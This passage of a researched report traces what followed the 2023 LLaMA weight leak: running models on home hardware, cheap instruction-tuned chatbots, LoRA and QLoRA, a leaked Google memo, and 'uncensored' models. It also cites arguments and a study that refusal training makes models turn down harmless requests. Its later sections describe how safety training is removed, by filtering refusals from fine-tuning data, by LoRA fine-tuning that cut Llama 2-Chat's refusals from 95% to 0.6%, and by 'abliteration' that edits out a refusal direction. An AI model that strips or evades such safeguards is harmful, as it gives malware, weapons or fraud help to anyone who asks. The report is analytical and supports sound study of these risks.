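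| 6-bit | 6.5 | 663 GB | no | yes |
| 4-bit | 4.8 | 493 GB | too tight | yes |
| 3-bit | 3.5 | 357 GB | yes | yes |

Two machines can hold the model at 8 bits with about 150 GB to spare, but not at the 16 bits of Meta's full-precision release. At 4 bits, the weights alone would nearly fill a single machine, leaving little room for the operating system and the text in progress, which can take up a lot of memory because the model accepts more than a million tokens. Anyone with only one machine could use 3 bits, with a larger loss of quality. Another option for models that do not fit is to read some of the weights from the solid-state drive as needed (Pinggy, 2026), but drives are much slower than memory.

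At 4 bits the processor reads about 25 GB for each token, less than the 41 GB that LLaMA-65B needed in March 2023. Each Mac Studio can read 1,200 GB per second. If the two machines take turns, each handling half the layers, the limit is about 47 tokens per second, and it could be higher if they read at the same time. A model that used all 816 billion parameters for every token would be limited to about 2.4 tokens per second on the same machines. Apple measured just over 36 tokens per second on four Mac Studios, according to Fernandez, who found no published speed for two.

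A small company or a wealthy enthusiast could buy the hardware. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* gave a starting price of $22,299 in November 2026, so two cost at least $44,598. Hosted services charged $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million of output, so the same money would buy about 8 billion tokens of each. At Apple's speed for four machines, generating that much output one request at a time would take about seven years. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to run the model at home. Better reasons are privacy and freedom from a provider's rules, which matters to people with legitimate projects and to people who want to misuse the model.

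At least one very large model had run on desktop machines before Muse Spark Open. In late 2025, heise's *Apple provides more details on MLX* reported that four 512 GB Mac Studios had run Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. People who want to run the strongest open-weight models themselves now need equipment worth tens of thousands of dollars, whereas in 2023 a well-equipped laptop could hold the whole LLaMA family.

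### Whether the tools needed the leak

Gerganov had written most of the necessary code before LLaMA existed. In 2022 he began ggml as a hobby and used it to run GPT-2. When OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model with freely downloadable weights, he found that he already had about 90% of the code he needed to run it, and he published whisper.cpp that autumn. By the time Meta announced LLaMA, ggml could also run GPT-J and quantise models to 4 bits. Gerganov calculated that the 65B model would need about 40 GB at that precision and would fit on a MacBook. LLaMA's design was close enough to GPT-J's that he only had to make small changes.

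Quantising language models also predated the leak. Researchers published GPTQ, the method behind GPTQ-for-LLaMA, in October 2022 and used it to compress OPT-175B and BLOOM to 3 or 4 bits per weight. In Gerganov's format, GPT-J would have taken about 3.8 GB, so by early March 2023 a laptop owner could have run a language model without any leaked files.

At first, few people seemed to want to run models on their own computers. Gerganov's GPT-2 program attracted "basically no interest" when he posted it online, and Whisper.cpp gained users slowly. llama.cpp, which shared much of the same code, was collecting GitHub stars within days faster than the popular image generator Stable Diffusion had. Gerganov credited the excitement over ChatGPT and the appeal of having a similar assistant on one's own device. GPT-2 was far too weak for that, while LLaMA, though not an assistant itself, was good enough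 to make one seem possible.

People wanted to use LLaMA because of its quality, and the leak let them. Without the leak, Gerganov might still have written llama.cpp, using a copy from Meta if it approved his form, but only approved researchers could have run LLaMA with it. That would also have affected the software's development. Gerganov worked on it in his spare time and relied on volunteers for new features, and they needed the weights to test changes on the 65B model or a Windows computer.

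Without the leak, llama.cpp would soon have had a lawful model to run. By 31 March 2023, three weeks after publishing llama.cpp, Gerganov had added support to ggml for Cerebras-GPT, a set of models that anyone could download and use commercially. Stable Diffusion had already shown that an openly released model could attract many home users without a leak if it was good enough. Better language models followed over the next few months, including Llama 2 in July. The leak probably brought the growth of these tools forward by between a few weeks and four months, or possibly longer if Meta would not have released Llama 2 to the public without the leak.

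## Cheap chatbots built on LLaMA, March to June 2023

The LLaMA that people first ran on their laptops was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. On 13 March, three days after Gerganov published llama.cpp, a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that followed instructions and cost less than $600 to make.

### Alpaca

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on instructions paired with good responses. Developers put every pair in the same format and adjust the weights to make the response more probable given the instruction. After thousands of varied examples, the model tends to treat any text in the instruction's place as a request and answer it.

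It is expensive to pay people to write thousands of examples. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe how they got an OpenAI model to write them instead:

1. They took 175 instructions with answers that people had written for an earlier project called Self-Instruct.
2. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, a relative of ChatGPT, and asked it for more of the same kind, 20 at a time.
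3. They collected 52,000 different instructions with responses, for which OpenAI charged less than $500.
4. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples for three hours on eight data-centre processors, which would cost less than $100 to rent.

The fine-tuning took 24 processor-hours. Meta had spent about 82,000 on the base model, more than 3,000 times as many.

Five of Alpaca's developers then compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, it is hard to distinguish a tie from a real preference of about 57% to 43%. The test questions also came from the same project as the seed examples. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited and that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974.

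The group put a demo online with a filter for harmful content and a hidden statistical watermark in the output. They took it down on 21 March, citing "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters", according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). They published the 52,000 examples and the code, but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. According to the project's instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Stanford Alpaca*, they would release the weights only if LLaMA's creators gave permission. They were also constrained by OpenAI's terms, which prohibited using its output to develop competing models.

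Withholding the weights had little effect, because by 16 March the hosting company Replicate had trained its own copy and published step-by-step instructions (Willison, 2023). Taori and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that once people knew such a simple recipe worked, publishing the data and code added little risk.

The Alpaca group almost certainly did not need the leak. It never stated how it got LLaMA, but it was the kind of university team Meta had invited to apply for access. It also followed Meta's licence and asked Meta before sharing anything derived from the weights. Its method did not require LLaMA either, since the training script also worked with OPT, a model anyone could lawfully download, though the resulting chatbot would probably have been worse. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the authors, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA.

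### Fine-tuning on one graphics card

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. For each weight, a standard training program stores the weight itself, the direction in which to adjust it and two running averages that smooth the adjustments. At four bytes each, these take 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB for a 7B model. Hobbyists did not own graphics cards with that much memory.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft, proposed it two years before the leak. A layer's weights are arranged in tables of numbers called matrices. If W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with

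W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is a small number such as 4 or 8. Training changes only B and A. In effect, A condenses the layer's input to r numbers and B expands those into a correction to the output. B starts out as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. The method relies on the assumption that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change to each matrix, even though the matrix itself is complicated.

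In LLaMA-7B, the matrices that each layer uses to decide which earlier words to attend to are 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights each. At rank 8, B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers. Adapting two matrices per layer, as Hu and colleagues often did, gives 131,072 trainable parameters in a layer of about 200 million weights, and 4.2 million across all 32 layers. Saved at 16 bits each, they take up about 8 MB, small enough to email, compared with 13.5 GB for the full model.

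The training program no longer has to store adjustments and averages for the frozen weights. The Alpaca project estimated that this cut the memory needed for the 7B model from 112 GB to about 28 GB. Within weeks of Alpaca's release, Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, published Alpaca-LoRA, which reproduced the training within hours on one RTX 4090 gaming card.

The 65B model still needed too much memory to fine-tune cheaply. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of that model takes more than 780 GB. Its method reduced this to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single workstation card, by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits. The program converts the weights back to 16 bits as needed and trains only the small matrices, which stay at 16 bits throughout.

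QLoRA also places more of its 16 possible 4-bit values near zero, where most of a trained model's weights lie, whereas llama.cpp spaced its values evenly. It quantises the scales as well as the weights, which saves about 3 GB on the 65B model. When GPU memory briefly runs short, it moves some of the optimiser's running statistics to the computer's main memory.

Dettmers and colleagues tested QLoRA on LLaMA models of all four sizes and found that it matched 16-bit LoRA on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They also found that adapting all the matrices in each layer matched full fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B, while adapting only two per layer did not. The method was still in use in 2026, when *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* used it to train a model that describes what proteins do.

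### Vicuna, Koala and the comparison with ChatGPT

Clark had guessed that someone would use LLaMA's weights to imitate ChatGPT within a couple of months, and it took four weeks. On 30 March a group called LMSYS, with members from five universities, released Vicuna, a 13B model trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a site called ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost of training at around $300.

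LMSYS had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, judge the results. GPT-4 helped write 80 questions in eight categories, read two chatbots' answers to each and scored them out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 points in total against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, and this became the headline claim of "90%* ChatGPT quality". In a note to the asterisk, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It had also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about code and mathematics.

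*Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) describes a 13B model from the University of California, Berkeley, trained in six hours for less than $100 on ChatGPT conversations and several public datasets. About 100 paid raters compared its answers with ChatGPT's on 180 questions that users had posted online. They preferred Koala or called it a tie in more than half the cases. The researchers had excluded questions about code because the raters could not reliably check the answers.

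Guanaco, which Dettmers and colleagues trained with QLoRA, came even closer to matching ChatGPT. Its 65B version took 24 hours to train on one GPU and scored 99.3% of ChatGPT's total on Vicuna's 80 questions. The training data was about 9,000 examples from volunteers who were not allowed to use GPT models, so a good chatbot could be built without copying OpenAI's output.

However, Dettmers and colleagues distrusted these scores, including their own, and concluded that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first, so Guanaco scored 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other. On Vicuna's 80 questions, GPT-4 ranked Vicuna above ChatGPT in head-to-head comparisons, but on a set of 953 questions it ranked ChatGPT well ahead. Human raters placed the smallest Guanaco model third of eight systems, while GPT-4 placed it last on the same questions.

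### Style and ability

The whole Koala team and one more colleague soon published the best-known criticism of such claims, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Paid raters again liked the results, and judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The researchers then tested the models on questions with known answers. The table gives the percentage correct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into a search engine. ChatGPT scored 31%.

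| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17 | 20 |
| broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| about 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Training on ordinary ChatGPT conversations made the models worse at factual questions and did not improve their scores on MMLU or a programming test. It did teach them to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how two machine-learning methods differ, the best imitation wrote a well-organised answer that was completely wrong, and a rater without training in the field could easily have preferred it.

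Imitating one narrow skill worked much better, as the last row shows. The models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text, although other developers were soon removing the refusals from such training data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training and that fine-tuning mainly changes how it presents that knowledge.

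Dettmers and colleagues' figures fit this view. The 7B LLaMA scored 35.1 on MMLU and the 65B scored 63.4, while turning either model into Guanaco changed its score by less than two points. Training the 7B model on other data raised its score to 44.5, but the resulting chatbot was among the worst at conversation. ChatGPT's advantage may be somewhat overstated, since Gudibande and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI had trained it on some of the test questions.

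The base model was the most valuable thing in the leak because a hobbyist could not have made it. Turning it into a pleasant assistant took a few hundred dollars but did not give it ChatGPT's knowledge. That may have been enough for spam or romance scams, where a convincing tone matters more than accuracy.

Open-weight models have since closed the gap with the ChatGPT of 2023, largely through better base models, as Gudibande and colleagues recommended. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than ten times as many as it used for the largest LLaMA. Imitation also worked better than their paper's title suggests when developers used far more examples of a particular skill. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 outputs from its own, stronger model, most of them containing step-by-step reasoning, and the fine-tuned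 models became much better at mathematics. Companies with private models kept improving theirs too, so open-weight models have had to keep improving to catch up.

### Which projects used leaked copies

Stanford eventually shared Alpaca without distributing LLaMA. The listing *tatsu-lab/alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), dated 13 April, offers a weight difference, a file made by subtracting LLaMA's weights from Alpaca's. The file is useless on its own, but anyone with LLaMA can add the two to get Alpaca. The Koala and Vicuna teams distributed their models in the same form.

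In principle, releasing only the difference from LLaMA's weights limited the chatbots to people whom Meta had approved, but the leak had made those weights available to everyone else. The *Koala* page by TheBloke, a prolific converter of models, lists the commands used to combine Berkeley's difference with a copy of LLaMA-7B from another user's Hugging Face account. The page also offered the combined model, so others could use it without obtaining either file.

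| Project | Made by | Where the maker got LLaMA | What others could download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Stanford | almost certainly from Meta | data and code, later a weight difference |
| Vicuna | five universities | not stated, probably from Meta | weight difference |
| Koala | Berkeley | not stated, probably from Meta | weight difference |
| Guanaco | University of Washington | not stated, probably from Meta | LoRA files |
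| Alpaca-LoRA | Eric J. Wang | not stated | code |
| Koala, combined version | TheBloke | another user's upload | complete model |

The best-known chatbots came from universities that qualified for Meta's programme, so they would probably have appeared even without the leak. The leak had more effect on who could use and modify them. Without it, people outside the programme could have read about Vicuna and tried the online demo, but few could have run it at home or trained it further.

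Nobody seems to have counted LLaMA derivatives in these months. The Stanford Daily reported that users had copied Alpaca's code on GitHub more than 2,400 times by 2 April, but copying code does not produce a new model, and many people never run the code they copy. Dettmers and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for their study and released 32. In November, *S-LoRA* (2023) put the number of LoRA files at "hundreds of thousands", which includes those for image generators and for language models unrelated to LLaMA.

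### The Google memo

On 4 May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published an internal Google document in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Someone had shared the document on a public chat server. Fortune (2023) named its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that it had circulated inside the company since early April. The document gave one employee's opinion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, believed it was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions, according to a Verge interview republished by TechYes.

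Sernau argued that outsiders working on LLaMA were overtaking Google. He wrote that experiments that had once required the output of a large research organisation now took "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". Because LoRA updates were cheap and developers could build on one another's, he expected many quick improvements to small models to outweigh the advantage of a giant one. He thought customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was comparable, and he advised Google to publish the weights of its own small models.

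Much of this rested on the evaluations of Vicuna and Koala. In his memo, Sernau called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect" but wrote that the best of these models were "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Within weeks, Gudibande and colleagues published evidence against that claim. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge also disputed the memo's conclusion, arguing that open-source AI was thriving but could not displace the leading private models.

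That judgement has proved more accurate than Sernau's main prediction. OpenAI and Google kept their lead over the models built on LLaMA, and people did pay for access. Repeated fine-tuning did not replace training from scratch either. A LoRA file works only with the base model it was made for, so people had to redo their fine-tuning each time Meta or another developer released a better base model.

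Sernau was right about several other things. He expected openly licensed models to replace the leaked weights as the basis for this work, and they began to within months. In February 2024, Google released the weights of its small Gemma models, a course like the one he had recommended. He also called Meta the "one clear winner", because outsiders were working for free to improve software built around its design. Meta did benefit from that work, and now publishes some of its own models in llama.cpp's format.

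## Models without refusals, from May 2023

The leaked LLaMA models were base models, so they had no refusal training to remove. The chatbots that people built on LLaMA that spring did refuse some requests, though their developers had mostly not intended this. They had trained the chatbots on ChatGPT's answers, some of which were refusals.

In May 2023, Eric Hartford, a software engineer, published LLaMA chatbots trained on the same kind of data with the refusals removed. He called them uncensored models, and others adopted the name.

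### WizardLM-Uncensored

Hartford began with WizardLM, a LLaMA chatbot fine-tuned on about 70,000 instructions and answers. In *Uncensored Models*, a blog post about the project, he explains that a model trained on refusals learns which requests to turn down and how to word the reply. One example he found in WizardLM's data was a word puzzle in which a spy hides "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The recorded answer declined to assist with espionage. A model trained on enough examples like this will refuse harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

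Hartford removed as many refusals and "biased answers" as he could find, adapting a script that someone had already written to do the same for Vicuna. He then fine-tuned LLaMA on the rest, following the WizardLM developers' method. The 7B version took about 26 hours on four rented data-centre processors, and he also published 13B and 30B versions.

He took the LLaMA-7B weights from another user's Hugging Face account, about two months after Meta had asked the site to remove such copies. Unlike most later uncensored models, WizardLM-Uncensored was therefore built on weights that Meta had not agreed to make public.

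### Hartford's reasons and the objections

Hartford accepted that a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make bombs, and he thought OpenAI's rules were "actually pretty good" for general purposes. But he objected to having the same rules in every model. He wrote that ChatGPT's answers reflected American popular culture and a progressive political bias, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved their own model.

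Hartford later asked GPT-4 to argue against him, expecting it to be more civil than his human critics, and published the result as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. GPT-4 objected that an extremist group could claim a model on the same grounds. A reader of the original post pointed out that Hartford had to decide which answers were biased before deleting them, so his own views influenced the data.

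A reporter's tests suggest that models without refusals are not neutral. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* describes asking two of Hartford's models about race and IQ. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored generated a reply that there was "some evidence" for a racial difference, while a later model, dolphin-llama2-7b, generated one that described such claims as myths or misconceptions.

Hartford's second reason was that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, and of legal activities such as erotic role-play. There is evidence that refusal training has drawbacks of this kind. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of Llama 2, used non-toxic prompts and found a sharper loss of helpfulness for some demographic groups than for others. But a developer could also fix this by training a model to refuse more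 selectively.

He also argued from ownership, writing "It's my computer, it should do what I want" and comparing the model to a toaster, a car and a knife. One weakness of the comparison is that a model, unlike a knife, talks to its owner. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that some uncensored models respond in a cheerful tone to plans for a bombing. He worried that they could encourage an isolated person to go further. The danger is plausible, but Hunter was describing demonstrations rather than actual attacks.

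Hartford's last reason was technical. He wanted developers to be able to add their own rules to a model that came with none. He told 404 Media that he did not oppose such rules but thought whoever runs the service should choose them, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each set their own. This makes sense for an organisation that offers a chatbot to the public, but someone running the model alone at home can leave the rules out.

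That was the main concern of David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at Berkeley. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023), he pointed out that none of a company's controls over a hosted service work on a private machine. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) adds that uncensored models will probably give detailed instructions for malware, weapons or drugs, though a detailed answer can still be wrong.

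Hartford answered that users are responsible for what they do with a model, as they are with a car. How convincing this is depends on the harm. Police and courts can investigate and punish fraud or harassment afterwards, which may deter others. Punishment is a much poorer safeguard against an attack that kills many people, but the models of 2023 were probably too weak to contribute much to one.

### Llama 2's refusals

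In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 as both base models and chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Uncensored 7B versions appeared within two days, according to *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023).

One early version, *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored*, came from a Hugging Face user called georgesung. Its files include a training record dated 19 July, the day after Meta's release. According to the model's description, georgesung fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conversations that Hartford had already filtered, which took about 19 hours on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The starting point appears to have been the base model, which had no refusals. If so, georgesung avoided Meta's safety training, rather than undoing it, by making a different chatbot from the same base.

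Harris described "Llama 2 Uncensored" as a model with its safety features stripped away, which is misleading if he meant this one. But his example shows that using such a model took little skill. One of his students installed it on a MacBook in 15 minutes and got "compelling, if not fully coherent" answers to questions about bombs and mass killing.

Other researchers tested whether they could remove the refusals from the chat models themselves. One of them was Ladish, who had predicted a wave of personalised spam when LLaMA leaked. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest chat model on harmful requests and answers. They used LoRA, the low-memory method that hobbyists were using, on one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the examples.

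They then asked the original and altered models 783 harmful questions in seven categories, such as hacking. To check that the fine-tuning had not damaged the model, they also tested both versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely ending for a short passage.

| Test | Llama 2-Chat 70B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions refused | 744 of 783 (95%) | 5 of 783 (0.6%) |
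| MMLU, correct answers | 62% | 63% |
| HellaSwag, correct answers | 82% | 83% |

A person read all of the altered model's answers to catch refusals that the automatic check had missed. The test measured whether the model tried to answer, not whether its answers would have worked. Meta's unaltered chat models also refused less reliably than the 95% rate implies. On a second set of harmful requests, a simple change to the prompt lowered their refusal rate to between 35% and 55%.

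Lermen and colleagues did not release their model, data or exact method. They thought that models of that generation posed limited danger, but they worried more about future ones because a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

In an experiment by Gopal and colleagues, seventeen people spent one to three hours posing as bioterrorists and questioning Llama 2's 70B chat model and an uncensored version of it. The chat model almost always refused openly malicious requests. The uncensored version nearly always tried to help, often after commenting on ethics, but no participant came away with a workable plan. The experiment had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it cannot show how much the model added to what was already online.

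Gopal and colleagues put the cost of fine-tuning the uncensored version at $200 and estimated that renting the computers to train Llama 2 70B from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million.

### Faster and cheaper methods

Removing refusals has since become much easier. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Programmers used this discovery to suppress refusals by editing the weights, a technique they call abliteration. In late 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool that automates the work.

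The process can now take a few minutes, according to NPR. The head of an AI security company said a $400 laptop was enough, which must refer to small models. NPR counted more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures the effect of these changes on Llama 3 models. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered versions complied with up to 95%. The changes hardly affected scores on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. Hartford had made a similar point in 2023, telling 404 Media that the information was already in the base model. Refusal training had left the knowledge in place, so an uncensored model is about as capable as the model it came from.

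Many models advertised as uncensored still refuse some requests. In a 2025 survey of 8,608 such models, Bahrad Sokhansanj found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests on average.

Developers have tried to make models forget dangerous material after training, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. Leaving the material out of the original training data seems to work better.

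### The Dolphin models

Hartford's own models became some of the most widely used. He started the Dolphin family in 2023 as an open imitation of Microsoft's Orca model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing and asked for no control over the result. It also gave a grant to TheBloke, who converted Hartford's models, among others.

Dolphin was less blunt than its reputation suggested. When 404 Media's reporter asked dolphin-llama2-7b about suicide methods, it responded with a warning and a hotline number, and answered the question only after the reporter insisted.

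Hartford has released Dolphin versions of several companies' models, including Llama 2 and models from the French company Mistral. Venice.ai, which sells access to both uncensored and ordinary models, commissioned one of the later versions. Dolphin is popular in large part because Ollama includes it in its catalogue.

### The 10a Labs census

The most detailed count of uncensored models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026). The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages where users publish files. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 5,367 of these as irrelevant and sorted the rest into the categories below.

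| Category | Repositories, January 2024 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

A compressed copy is an existing uncensored model that someone has quantised or converted to run on ordinary hardware. Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but popular producers raised that average. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, and without that account the average falls to 1.9.

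At least 1,055 accounts had made original models, and 61% of those accounts had published only one. Copying was much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest alone made 36%. That account takes requests from users, and the owner of one of the other two describes himself as part of its team.

Users published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before Weidmann's tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. In November 2025, they made 132 originals with the tool, 55.5% of that month's total. They made about 106 in other ways, slightly more than the earlier monthly average, so at first the tool seems to have added to other methods without replacing them.

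Western companies had made the underlying model in 57% of the 12,360 cases and Chinese companies in 38%. Llama accounted for 52% of the Western-based repositories whose model family 10a Labs could identify, or roughly 30% of all repositories. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 80% of the Chinese group, also about 30% of the total. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has stayed between 43% and 51% since. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide use and found no general preference for Chinese models among the producers.

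The researchers also searched GitHub for software that used these models. Among 44,705 candidates, they found 1,643 applications that included, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Dolphin models powered 499 of the applications, or 30%.

People were publishing about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before Weidmann's tool came out. 10a Labs links the increase to Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions, and argues that ease of use mattered more than the number of models available.

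10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The last category is vague enough to include a lot of unpleasant but legal material. 10a Labs classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous and none as harmless, not even the document-processing programs. Nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators.

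None of these numbers measures use or harm, because a malicious program that nobody runs counts the same as one that a criminal uses every day. The applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each, which suggests that most had few users. The census also left out private repositories, Chinese hosting sites and files shared directly, so it probably missed some of the people most determined to avoid attention.

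The classification is uncertain too. GPT-5 sorted the Hugging Face repositories in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not check its accuracy against human judgement. Using a different method, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with new ones rising from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. That is more than three times the number of original models that 10a Labs found a year later. Both studies found rapid growth, but neither total is a reliable count of distinct models.

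### Why takedowns do not remove the copies

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 the company removed a model that its creator had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. The same creator's other "unrestricted" models stayed up, and the company did not explain why it treated them differently.

Removing a model works only if nobody has copied it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM 2, a successor to the model that Hartford had altered, a few hours after releasing it because they had forgotten to test it for toxicity. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again. When the earlier WizardLM models disappeared as well, the GitHub user ethanc8 (2024) listed surviving copies in *Mirrors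 of deleted WizardLM models* and asked readers to add more.

Users sometimes organise the copying in advance. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai announced it would ban models made to imitate real people. Users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Compressed copies are harder to find than exact ones. Quantising a model changes its file, so a search for the original's digital fingerprint will miss the new version, which may also have a different name and owner. Hartford's LLaMA models have spread this way. arkonus's *WizardLM 7B uncensored GGUF* is a compressed version of the smallest, and another account's *WizardLM 30B Uncensored* page reproduces Hartford's description of the largest. Even if a site found every copy, users could make a new uncensored version from the official model.

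Takedowns could still make these models harder for casual users to find. 10a Labs notes that changes at a few large copying accounts would affect more of the supply than comparable action against the original producers. One such account, responsible for 936 compressed copies (11% of the total), disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. They write that copies of its models persist elsewhere, but do not say how many are still available or whether fewer people now download them. Weidmann told NPR that he was preparing in case sites banned abliterated models.

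### How much of this came from the leak

Few of the uncensored models in use today contain leaked weights. The table shows where some of the best-known ones came from.

| Uncensored model | Underlying model | How the public got the underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-7B-Uncensored | LLaMA-7B | unauthorised copies |
| llama2_7b_chat_uncensored | Llama 2 7B | Meta's release |
| dolphin-llama2-7b | Llama 2 7B | Meta's release |
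| Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral | Mixtral | Mistral's release |
| Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition | Mistral Small 24B | Mistral's release |

The 10a Labs census begins in January 2024, months after Llama 2's release, and its Llama group does not separate the leaked generation from later ones. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* covers the earlier period. If new models had kept appearing at 42 a month from April 2023 until Llama 2 came out in mid-July, that period would account for about 150 of the 11,598 models. Even at three times that rate, the share would be under 4%. Some people kept using LLaMA after July, but they had little reason to once better models were available.

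The leak's indirect effect was larger. Hartford developed his approach on LLaMA, and georgesung applied his filtered data to Llama 2 a day after its release. By then Hartford and others had about ten weeks of practice and an audience for the results.

They could have got that practice without LLaMA. Hartford's post lists several other base models that anyone could lawfully download, including GPT-NeoX and MPT-7B. Hartford notes that the chat version of MPT-7B had also picked up ChatGPT's refusals. The same filtering would have worked on it. In 2022, before LLaMA existed, the creator of GPT-4chan had trained an EleutherAI model to produce hate speech in the style of 4chan. Hugging Face eventually removed the model after more than 1,500 downloads, but Harris found it still available elsewhere.

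The leak therefore probably brought uncensored chatbots forward by weeks or a few months and made the first ones better. If it also led Meta to publish Llama 2, it would be more responsible for the uncensored models that followed, since about 30% of the repositories in the 10a Labs census use a Llama model. Without Llama models, though, developers could still have used Qwen and Mistral's models.

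## Lawful substitutes for the leaked model, April to December 2023

The leaked files gave people an advantage only until they could lawfully download something as good. This interval, the replacement time, was 137 days for the largest model, LLaMA-65B, counting from 3 March 2023. LLaMA-65B remained the best language model anyone could download until Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. For the smaller LLaMA models, the replacement time was about two to seven months, depending on how strict the comparison is and how much memory the user had.

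### The models and their scores

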